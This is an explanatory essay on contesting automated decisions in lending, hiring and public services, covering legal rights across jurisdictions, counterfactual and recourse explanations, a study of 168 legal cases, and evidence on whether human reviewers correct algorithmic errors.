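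Even a claimant who wins usually gets only a new decision, and the council may lawfully refuse her again after making proper inquiries. Private lenders have no duty to make such inquiries.

### The rights compared

| Law | Trigger | Human's role | Explanation owed | Remedy | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes on request | Information about the decision | A chance to contest | ICO and courts |
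| China, Article 24 | Solely automated decision with a major effect | Unspecified | On request | Refusal of automation | Regulators and courts |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Decides after an opt-out, or hears an appeal | Notice beforehand, more on request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | None required | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | Review | Data protection authority and courts |
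| Quebec | Exclusively automated decision | Hears observations | Data, reasons and main factors, on request | Possible change of decision | Privacy commission |
| Colorado | Software materially influences an adverse decision | Reviews, if commercially reasonable | Plain description within 30 days | Correction and reconsideration | Attorney general |
| California SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | Corroborates before action | Notice afterwards, data description on request | Bar on using uncorroborated output | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
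| Canada, federal directive | Federal department uses software in an administrative decision | Decides at the two highest impact levels | How and why the department decided | Existing appeals | Federal government |
| US due process | Government takes liberty or property | Holds a hearing | Notice of reasons | Hearing and appeal | Courts |

The last column may matter most to someone whom a company ignores. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects that residents can't sue companies and that many industries are exempt. SB 947 doesn't let workers sue either, although an earlier version provided for civil actions, according to a California Legislature (2026) analysis.

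Companies have a serious reason to resist private lawsuits. If a law awarded $500 for every late notice, a lender that sent 4,000 notices one day late would owe $2 million for a mistake that harmed almost nobody. Legislators could avoid this by letting people sue only for a review or a correction.

But people who have a right to sue may not use it. AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public law blog, reports very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over ten years, although automation is common across the UK government. Most people can't afford to go to court over a small benefit or loan, and those who don't know that software was involved have no reason to try.

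## What a person needs in order to act on a decision or contest it

A right to challenge a decision is of little use to a loan applicant who doesn't know what to put in the challenge. If she writes only that the refusal is unfair, even a conscientious reviewer has nothing to check. Most laws therefore require an explanation. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Edwards and Veale's 2017 warning that even an accurate explanation isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. Which explanation she can use depends on whether she wants to qualify for a future loan or show that the lender was wrong to refuse this one.

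### The smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions without describing the model. A counterfactual explanation states how the person's data would have had to differ for the outcome to change. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future.

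A computer finds the counterfactual by solving this problem:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's recorded data, f is the model, which stays fixed, y′ is the result she wanted, and x′ is the altered data the computer is looking for. The first term measures how far the model's result for x′ is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The computer tries different values of x′ and keeps raising λ, the weight on the first term, until the result is close enough to y′.

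The answer depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Suppose the typical variation is 10 for income (in thousands of euros) and 1 for missed payments. The applicant with an income of 44, one missed payment and a score of 18 could reach the cut-off of 20 by earning €4,000 more, a distance of 4/10 = 0.4. Having no missed payment would raise her score to 22, but at a distance of 1/1 = 1. The computer therefore reports the change in income, which doesn't help her if the missed payment was actually somebody else's.

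Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual isn't always the most useful, and recommend giving people several. They also point out that European law lets people correct inaccurate data but doesn't require companies to reveal which data affected the decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of entries. Pasquale imagines a lender that holds 500 facts about each applicant, including groceries and music playlists. An applicant given a counterfactual that mentions a missed payment would know which of the 500 to check first.

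The researchers tried the method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The network was small, but its 941 weights were still far too many to explain to a student. For each of five students, the researchers asked what changes would have produced an average predicted grade. For the two Black students, the changes included being white, which is evidence that the model used race. For the white students, the only change was to the exam score, although the same model had scored them. A counterfactual that leaves out race is therefore not evidence that race was irrelevant.

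### The cheapest change a person can make

Nobody can act on advice to be a different race. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things that are open to change. Their version of the problem is:

minimise cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = +1  and  a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a change to the person's data, +1 stands for approval, and A(x) is the set of changes this person could make. The solution is the easiest feasible change that flips the outcome. In the loan example, the applicant can raise her income but can't undo a missed payment, so the easiest action is to earn €4,000 more.

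If she could add at most €3,000 to her income, the software would find no solution, which would prove that she has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues point out that the earlier method can't prove this, because its search can fail even when a route exists. Before adopting a model, a lender can use their tool to check how many people the model would leave without any route to approval. Publishing the formula doesn't replace this check, because even a simple formula can leave people unable to get approved if it relies on their age or sets the cut-off out of reach.

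But the restriction that makes the advice practical also makes it useless for finding mistakes. Since nobody can change the past, a program built to this definition will never include the missed payment. Even when the program works as intended, its advice to the applicant with the false record will be to earn more. Huang and Grote argue more generally that the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race or age, tend to be ones people can't easily change, while recourse concerns only those they can. A single counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve both purposes.

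### When the cut-off moves

Suppose the applicant follows the advice, and the lender raises its cut-off to 21 in the meantime.

| | Score | Cut-off 20 | Cut-off 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised to 48, missed payment still on record | 20 | Approved | Refused |
| Income still 44, false missed payment removed | 22 | Approved | Approved |

The correction succeeds under both cut-offs, but partly by luck, because it would also fail at a cut-off of 23. The more important difference is that a challenge concerns the original decision. The lender should have approved her when the cut-off was 20, regardless of any later changes.

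The advice can fail even if the lender doesn't change its policy. Suppose the lender has money for 100 loans, and exactly 100 applicants score 20 or more. It tells 30 refused applicants how to reach 20, and all of them do it. Now 130 people qualify for 100 loans, so the lender has to raise the cut-off, and the people who did just enough to reach 20 are the first to miss out. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes that lenders predict the new cut-off and give people a higher target from the start. In experiments, this made the advice significantly more likely to work. Setting a separate target for each person could raise the success rate further, but the people following the advice would have to do more.

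In one version of Jabbari's scheme, the lender would also choose which refused applicants to advise. That could spare some people wasted effort, but it would keep them from learning something true about their own applications. Competition from new applicants also makes recourse less reliable. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated both kinds of competition and found that recourse stayed reliable over time only under a small set of conditions.

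A safety margin helps, but it makes the target harder for the applicant to reach. To reach 21 with the missed payment on record, she would need an income of €50,000. She would have to earn €6,000 more instead of €4,000, and the extra €2,000 may prove unnecessary. Margins against a changing model can make the advice substantially harder to follow, according to *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025). Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could take on the risk of a model change instead, by agreeing in a contract to honour its stated terms for a set period.

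Some advice also stops working once people follow it. Pasquale mentions that people who repay on time may be more likely to buy detergent in bulk. If a lender rewarded this and told refused applicants so, they would buy detergent without becoming any better at repaying loans. Once the lender retrained its model on the new data, detergent would no longer predict repayment, and buying it would no longer help. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) warns that applicants may fail for this kind of reason even after doing what they were told, and advises against relying on standard recourse explanations. It finds that advice holds up better if it aims to improve the outcome the lender cares about. For a loan, that outcome is repayment, and earning more would probably improve it.

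### When a decision is contestable

Researchers have defined recourse precisely for years but have been much vaguer about contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues try to define contestation more precisely in their May 2026 paper. They compare the decision a lender actually made with two it could have made.

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Let x be her true features, p(x) the true probability of repayment given those features, and τ the lender's threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve if p(x) > τ and to refuse otherwise. The actual decision is based instead on the recorded features x̃ and the model's estimate p̂(x̃). It is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if it differs from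 the epistemically correct one.

A decision can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable, and vice versa. Suppose a lender correctly judges that an applicant has little chance of repaying and refuses her, but she would have won the lottery the next month and repaid in full. The refusal is normatively contestable, though no evidence available at the time could have shown this. Now suppose the lender refuses an applicant because her record shows a false missed payment, but she would in fact have lost her job and defaulted. The refusal fits what would have happened, but it is still epistemically contestable because the lender would have approved anybody with her true record.

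These definitions hold decision-makers to their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender is more likely to give way if the applicant can show that it broke its own rule. But the definitions leave out complaints about the rule itself, which they acknowledge can be just as serious. A lender that prefers customers who run up late fees could meet its own standard, and its customers would have nothing to contest under these definitions.

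### Why a suspicious explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues show why explanations rarely expose wrong decisions by conflicting with common sense, even if common sense is right. Many researchers had expected explanations to expose wrong decisions this way.

An applicant can't prove that her refusal was wrong just by showing that the lender would have approved her if one trivial detail had been different. A common intuition is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. If that applies here, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the hypothetical approval rather than the refusal. The intuition also fails near any cut-off. For example, the formula refuses an applicant with one missed payment and an income of €47,999 but approves her at €48,000. Some sharp boundaries are also justified, such as the one between a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who apply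 for the same loan.

Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for imaginary people similar to the applicant. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems absurd, and it may well mean that the model's estimates are wrong for some people like her, but the errors could be too small to change anyone's decision. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions that almost guarantee an outcome. It too can show only that the decision for someone similar to her is wrong.

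Nearly every model is wrong about some people, so a lender can admit that its model was wrong about a similar applicant and still stand by its refusal. An explanation can still help the applicant find evidence of an error in their own case. For example, if a counterfactual explanation says the loan would have been approved without a missed payment on the applicant's record, the applicant knows to look for the bank statement that proves the payment was made.

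### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person. Suppose that of ten models the lender had equal reason to choose, seven refuse an applicant and three approve her. Whichever prediction is correct, at least three of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.

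This is a good reason to look at her case again but a weaker reason to approve the loan. The 30% applies before the lender has chosen a model. It isn't the probability that her refusal was a mistake, and most of the models refused her. The calculation also assumes that her recorded data are correct, so it can't help if they are wrong.

Incorrect data are a stronger ground for a challenge. The applicant has to prove what the correct data are and show that the model would have decided differently with them. A bank statement proves that she missed no payment. With that correction, the formula gives 22. This shows that the refusal was wrong only if the formula is right, but a lender can hardly reject her challenge by arguing that its own formula is unreliable.

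The third kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts the model never considered. The applicant who missed a payment while in hospital can argue that her score would be different if it took the hospital stay into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and prove that giving an ideal model more facts does not increase its errors on average.

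Real lending differs from this ideal in two ways. First, lenders usually have no model that includes the new fact, so a person has to judge how much it matters. Second, the proof assumes that the lender sees the extra facts whether they help or hurt the applicant, but applicants will mention a stay in hospital and keep quiet about a job that is about to end. A sensible lender would therefore ask a few questions before accepting an applicant's explanation, but should still consider it.

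Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to all this. The right to express a view would let them submit new facts, and the right to an explanation could cover conflicting models and a chance to test different data. This reading goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, in which the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation.

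### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote (August 2026) examine three kinds of mistake and how likely a counterfactual is to reveal each one.

Counterfactuals can be strong evidence of discrimination. If an employer's model would have given a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, he has a reason to demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have got him the interview. But the right counterfactual may be hard to find. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, she would have to test every combination of such changes. Even if each characteristic has only two values, there are seven combinations to test for three characteristics and 63 for six.

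An employer has no incentive to volunteer an explanation that would damage it. It could instead truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have got her the interview. Huang and Grote cite the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who call this selective disclosure "explanation hacking".

Even the right counterfactual may need support from other evidence. Employers rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test. Confirmation that a better result would have got him an interview could have helped him challenge the rejection, but he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his result and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to prove the second point. An applicant without such evidence could receive the same explanation and be unable to use it.

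Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows him where the model went wrong, but he will notice only if he knows a fair amount about diet, iron and his own illness.

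Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find simple errors in the data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that a lower ratio would have been enough, she could work out that hers is already lower and spot the mistake. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about her savings instead. Sending Aisha her record and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable.

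### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looks at what happened to people who did contest automated decisions. Stewart describes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

1. The decision-maker gives no reason.
2. It gives a reason, but the person can't check it.
3. The person has evidence but nowhere to present it.
4. An appeal exists, but it has no criteria for success.
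5. The person wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

Explanation laws deal mainly with the first problem, and Stewart argues that the second gets too little attention. To examine it, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. Stewart recorded whether the people bringing each case got access to evidence about the system, such as its inputs, its outputs or the results of comparable cases.

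| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Of the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without it. That one case concerned a Californian unemployment system that had locked out large numbers of people, and political pressure brought about its reversal. All six failures with full access to evidence were claims against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what their users post, so the evidence could not help the plaintiffs.

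The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Among cases with access to evidence, 94% succeeded whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed. That fits Stewart's argument, but four cases is a very small sample. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, since this breakdown covers 121 resolved cases and the main table covers 120.

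The gap between 93% and 9% doesn't mean that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies often settle once damaging documents come out. Government agencies and other well-funded parties got access in every resolved case they brought. Stewart acknowledges these limits and uses the results to identify where challenges fail, not to prove causation.

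Part of the association may also come from how Stewart defined access. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim remained general. Plaintiffs with a specific claim presumably have a better case anyway. Stewart also classified all the cases alone. Rechecking 50 of them two weeks later, Stewart reached the same answer about access in 47, which shows consistency but not that anyone else would agree.

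If every pending case without access succeeded and every pending case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% and 72%, respectively. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on 11 resolved cases. The sample also leaves out ordinary applicants, such as someone who sent her lender a bank statement and quietly got her loan, because a settlement counted as a success only if it reached $50,000.

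### A right to question the model

If the decision-maker can't be trusted to choose the most useful counterfactual, the obvious alternative is to let the person affected by the decision choose. Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have similar access, and Stewart has worked out the details of a legal right to it.

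Under Stewart's proposal, a person could ask for access within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. She could then submit up to 50 altered copies of her application to the same version of the model that had assessed her. She would see the scores but not the model's inner workings. In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system with a cut-off of 0.60 gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This doesn't automatically get her the job, but the employer has to explain why an older degree should count against her.

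The applicant with the false record would need only one query. She would enter an income of 44 and no missed payments, see 22, and know that her bank statement is worth sending. The applicant who was in hospital would learn much less, because the formula has no field for a hospital stay and none of her 50 queries could include it. She needs a right to add facts, which a right to query doesn't provide.

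Fifty queries would usually be enough to test the obvious suspicions. Stewart estimates that a standard set of tests for protected characteristics would take 10 to 15. But fifty would not cover all 63 combinations of six characteristics, so people would have to decide what to test first. Huang and Grote mention starting with the most plausible explanation or spreading the queries across different kinds of feature.

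### Secrecy and gaming

A company may object that queries would give away its model, and for a simple model they would. The applicant already knows her score is 18. If she asks for the score with an income of 45, she gets 18.5, and with no missed payments she gets 22. Anyone who guesses that the formula just adds and subtracts can then write it down in full. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to copy with 50 queries, but 1,000 refused applicants could pool theirs to get 50,000.

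Huang and Grote add that outsiders might infer sensitive information about other people from the answers. The known protections work only if the number of queries is limited, and every limit makes a person less likely to find the mistake in her own case. A regulator or a licensed representative could ease this conflict by running the tests and passing on only the relevant results. Stewart would require this for fraud detection. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling deals with trade secrets in a similar way.

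Another worry is that people will use what they learn to trick the system. Huang and Grote point out that already privileged people would be best placed to do this, so inequality could grow. The risk is more serious for some features than others. If an applicant learns that income counts, she can raise her score honestly by earning more, and a lender can ask for payslips to catch those who lie. But if detergent purchases count, she can raise her score just by buying detergent, which is arguably a reason not to use them. The risk also concerns future applications more than challenges to past ones, because an applicant who challenges a decision still has to prove that her record is false, even if she knows the formula.

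A vendor could also cheat by programming its system to recognise test queries and answer them without the bias it shows to real applicants, much as some carmakers cheated in emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and records of how the system handled each query. Without such checks, a biased company could use the right to query to make itself look fair.

### Who has to do the work

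Counterfactuals are easy to understand. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that, between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have happened. But Yaojun could understand his counterfactual and still not see that it was wrong. Studies that ask people how clear they find an explanation may therefore not show whether people can use it. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) acknowledges this limitation and leaves later research to measure whether people can make informed decisions with the explanations they get.

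Huang and Grote would provide case workers, who could help as a doctor does when asking a patient about a headache. The patient may know her own habits but not which of them are relevant. A case worker who had seen similar challenges could have told Behm to ask about the personality test. This help is expensive. If 4% of the 4,000 applicants a lender refuses each week wanted an hour of it, that would take 160 hours, or about four full-time case workers. Stewart would reduce the work by automatically running a standard set of tests whenever somebody asks and reporting the results in plain language, with publicly funded help for difficult cases.

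It is also unclear why the refused applicant should have to find the error at all. She is often the only person who can recognise a false record, but she has to see it first. A lender could take over most of the searching, at very little cost, by sending every refused applicant the data it had used. Stewart would shift more of the burden to the company, which would have to justify any large unexplained difference that a test showed. If the company had failed to keep the old version of the model, the missing evidence would count against it.

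Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that automating a decision may be questionable if the decision-maker can't afford to support challenges. That conclusion is premature, because a loan officer's decision may be even harder to challenge. Nobody can give the same officer the same file minus one missed payment and see what changes. Stewart makes a related point in favour of testing algorithms, which produce exact scores that people can compare. Automation can make evidence easier to obtain if the company lets people obtain it.

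The burden is hardest to shift for evidence meant to overrule the estimate. The applicant who was in hospital can prove that she was there, but to change the lender's estimate she also has to show that people who miss a payment in hospital usually repay. She has no data on this, though the lender may have some if it recorded why past borrowers missed payments. If it didn't, she has to rely on the person who reads her letter finding her explanation convincing.

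## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A reviewer who reads a refused applicant's letter can err by upholding a wrong refusal or overturning a correct one. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns more wrong refusals than correct ones, which is difficult when most of the machine's refusals are correct.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, h the share of those wrong refusals that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right refusals that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is then:

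e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers wrong refusals that the reviewer misses, and the second covers correct refusals that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applicants a week and 5% of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers X and Y each catch 40% of the wrong refusals, but X overturns 3% of the correct ones and Y only 1%.

| | Wrong refusals left | New wrong approvals | Total errors | Error rate |
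|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 | 5% |
| Reviewer X | 120 | 114 | 234 | 5.85% |
| Reviewer Y | 120 | 38 | 158 | 3.95% |

X makes things worse despite correcting 80 refusals and leaving 97% of the right ones alone. In general, review reduces the error rate only if

h / f > (1 − e) / e

If 5% of refusals are wrong, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. A reviewer who overturns 40% of the wrong refusals must therefore overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the right ones. If the lender improves its model until only 1% of refusals are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99.

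This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. A wrong refusal can leave somebody without a car and the job that depended on it, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt she can't repay. If a wrong refusal is twice as bad, X's 80 corrections count as 160 and outweigh the 114 new mistakes.

The formula also helps identify which files to send to a reviewer. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the model in use was wrong about half of the 80 people on whom the two disagreed. For these people e is 50% and the required ratio is 1, so a reviewer only has to do better than chance, though their files may also be harder to judge. Applicants who send in evidence of a mistake are also good candidates for review, because the lender is more likely to have been wrong about them than about refused applicants in general.

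### What 1,411 professionals did with a machine's advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how professionals use a machine's recommendations. In the first of three steps, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, which stood in for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they borrowed the equivalent of €4.30, saw it triple, and decided how much to give back to the lender.

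The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. Leaving these out of the "fair" models reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85%. The researchers had no separate test data and warn that the models may work less well on new people.

1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of them decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

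The professionals relied mostly on their own judgment. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had, but they earned no more with advice than without it. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

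The advice had only a weak influence, but it changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no gender bias. The generic model strongly favoured men, and professionals advised by it discriminated against women. It also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. People's own stated preferences affected their choices as much with a model as without one.

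So the professionals ignored enough good advice to lose money and followed enough biased advice to discriminate. This weakens the case for relying on a human to filter out a machine's bias. However, the experiment didn't test review, because the professionals were choosing between strangers for a few euros and couldn't ask questions or look at documents. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many wrong refusals a loan officer with the whole file would catch.

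Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain the results. They thought they were best at judging a person's specific situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had been right. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, so an employer that wants fair decisions can't rely on reviewers' own sense of what is fair.

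### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias mostly lowers h, because a reviewer who trusts the machine lets its wrong refusals through. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, raises f, because the reviewer disregards a machine that is usually right. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion, but other studies have found the reverse.

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Expertise and access to the original images were not enough to prevent this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times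 as often as the matches were correct.

Which tendency is stronger may depend on the task. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that aversion often appears when algorithms make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a loan, whereas the radiologists and the police officers were interpreting images. One exception is VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

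People can also trust a machine selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on advice more when it supported what they already believed. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An average can hide such differences, because a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong refusals in one group and 20% in another of the same size still has an h of 40%.

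Evidence is mixed on whether explaining the machine's output helps reviewers correct it. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with a computer's recommendation. They chose significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. But a 2023 study cited by the EDPS suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, especially when the task is hard and the explanation simple. Both results may hold if explanations help when the reviewer can check them. A loan officer can check "one missed payment: minus four points" against a bank statement, but a plausible reason for choosing a drug may only make the choice more convincing.

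Most evidence on teams of people and machines is also discouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Compared with the better one alone, the combination tended to do worse on decision tasks. It did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds, a reviewer who only reconsiders the same data will become less useful as models improve.

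The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from the child welfare office in Allegheny County, where call workers see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. A technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some scores, so researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

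Unlike the participants in the Commission's experiment, these workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, so a strange score might conflict with what they had just heard. The evidence comes from a single office, and a worker who rejects a miscalculated score doesn't necessarily make the right decision about the child. Still, it shows that people can notice errors when they have information the software doesn't.

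### Green's objection: false reassurance

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies* examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms.

1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid, and the public has good reason to object.
2. Oversight policies answer the objection by allowing the algorithms as long as a person supervises them.
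3. Most evidence indicates that people can't supervise them reliably.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms acceptable without making them any less flawed.

Green applies this to *State v. Loomis*, in which the court let judges consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court relied on the judge's discretion, which didn't resolve whether COMPAS was good enough to do that.

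Green thinks an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if officials often have to override it because it is inaccurate, or if it ignores something essential to the decision. The EDPS has since taken a similar position in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. It considers a system defective if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says nobody should put such a system into use until the risks are under control.

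The third step is the questionable one. The evidence Green cites mostly concerns people who second-guess a score, and he acknowledges the Allegheny result as an exception. Someone who gives a missed payment less weight than the model does is probably making the decision worse, but someone who learns from a bank statement that the payment was on time is correcting a factual error, not second-guessing the score. Improving the algorithm can't prevent every such error, because no lender can list in advance all the facts that might matter. A fair version of Green's conclusion is that human review doesn't make a bad model safe, though it can correct some of a good model's mistakes.

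Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who name four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who had all four might do much better than the people in most studies. Green would answer that an agency should have to prove this before adopting the system.

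Johann Laux goes further and assumes that reviewers will sometimes be biased, careless or too close to the company. The EDPS summarises his six principles of "institutionalised distrust", which would require organisations to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people decide together, limit what each body may do, accept challenges in court, and publish how well the oversight performed in tests. This is close to Green's demand for evidence and public approval. The expense would be reasonable for a national welfare system but not for a shop that offers credit on washing machines.

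### Who takes the blame

One of Wagner's examples of quasi-automation, or rubber-stamping, is the software that police use to pick out air passengers for searches. Officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because the police use the searches to find out whether the software works. An officer who skipped searches that looked unpromising would spoil the test. Yet each search is legally the officer's decision, and the officer is personally liable for mistakes. Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

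Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title phrase for cases where the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

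Early news reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had cut corners on testing valves and ignored a filter that kept clogging.

One can object that this lets careless people off too easily. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She clearly bears some responsibility. According to the EDPS, the official investigation also found that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

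Wagner suggests applying the "just culture" of European aviation law, under which staff aren't punished for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience but do answer for gross negligence. If a caseworker confirms a false accusation of fraud after ten seconds because the agency's targets allow no more, the agency should be responsible. The caseworker should be responsible if they had plenty of time and never opened the file. Either way, the person falsely accused needs the accusation withdrawn, and disciplining the caseworker doesn't do that.

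Blame also affects how well people review. If a reviewer approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the lender can see the mistake. If the reviewer upholds a wrong refusal, the applicant usually goes away and nobody learns that she would have repaid. A reviewer who fears blame therefore has a reason to uphold refusals whatever the file contains.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Staff could change a person's category but rarely did. According to the Dutch authority's document, their handbook pointed out that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

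### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch authority released its document as a consultation draft in March 2025. The final version followed in July, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The draft and the EDPS's report and checklist agree on most of what a reviewer needs, but none of them is binding. The EDPS wrote its checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that companies responding to the Dutch consultation asked what legal force the guidance would have.

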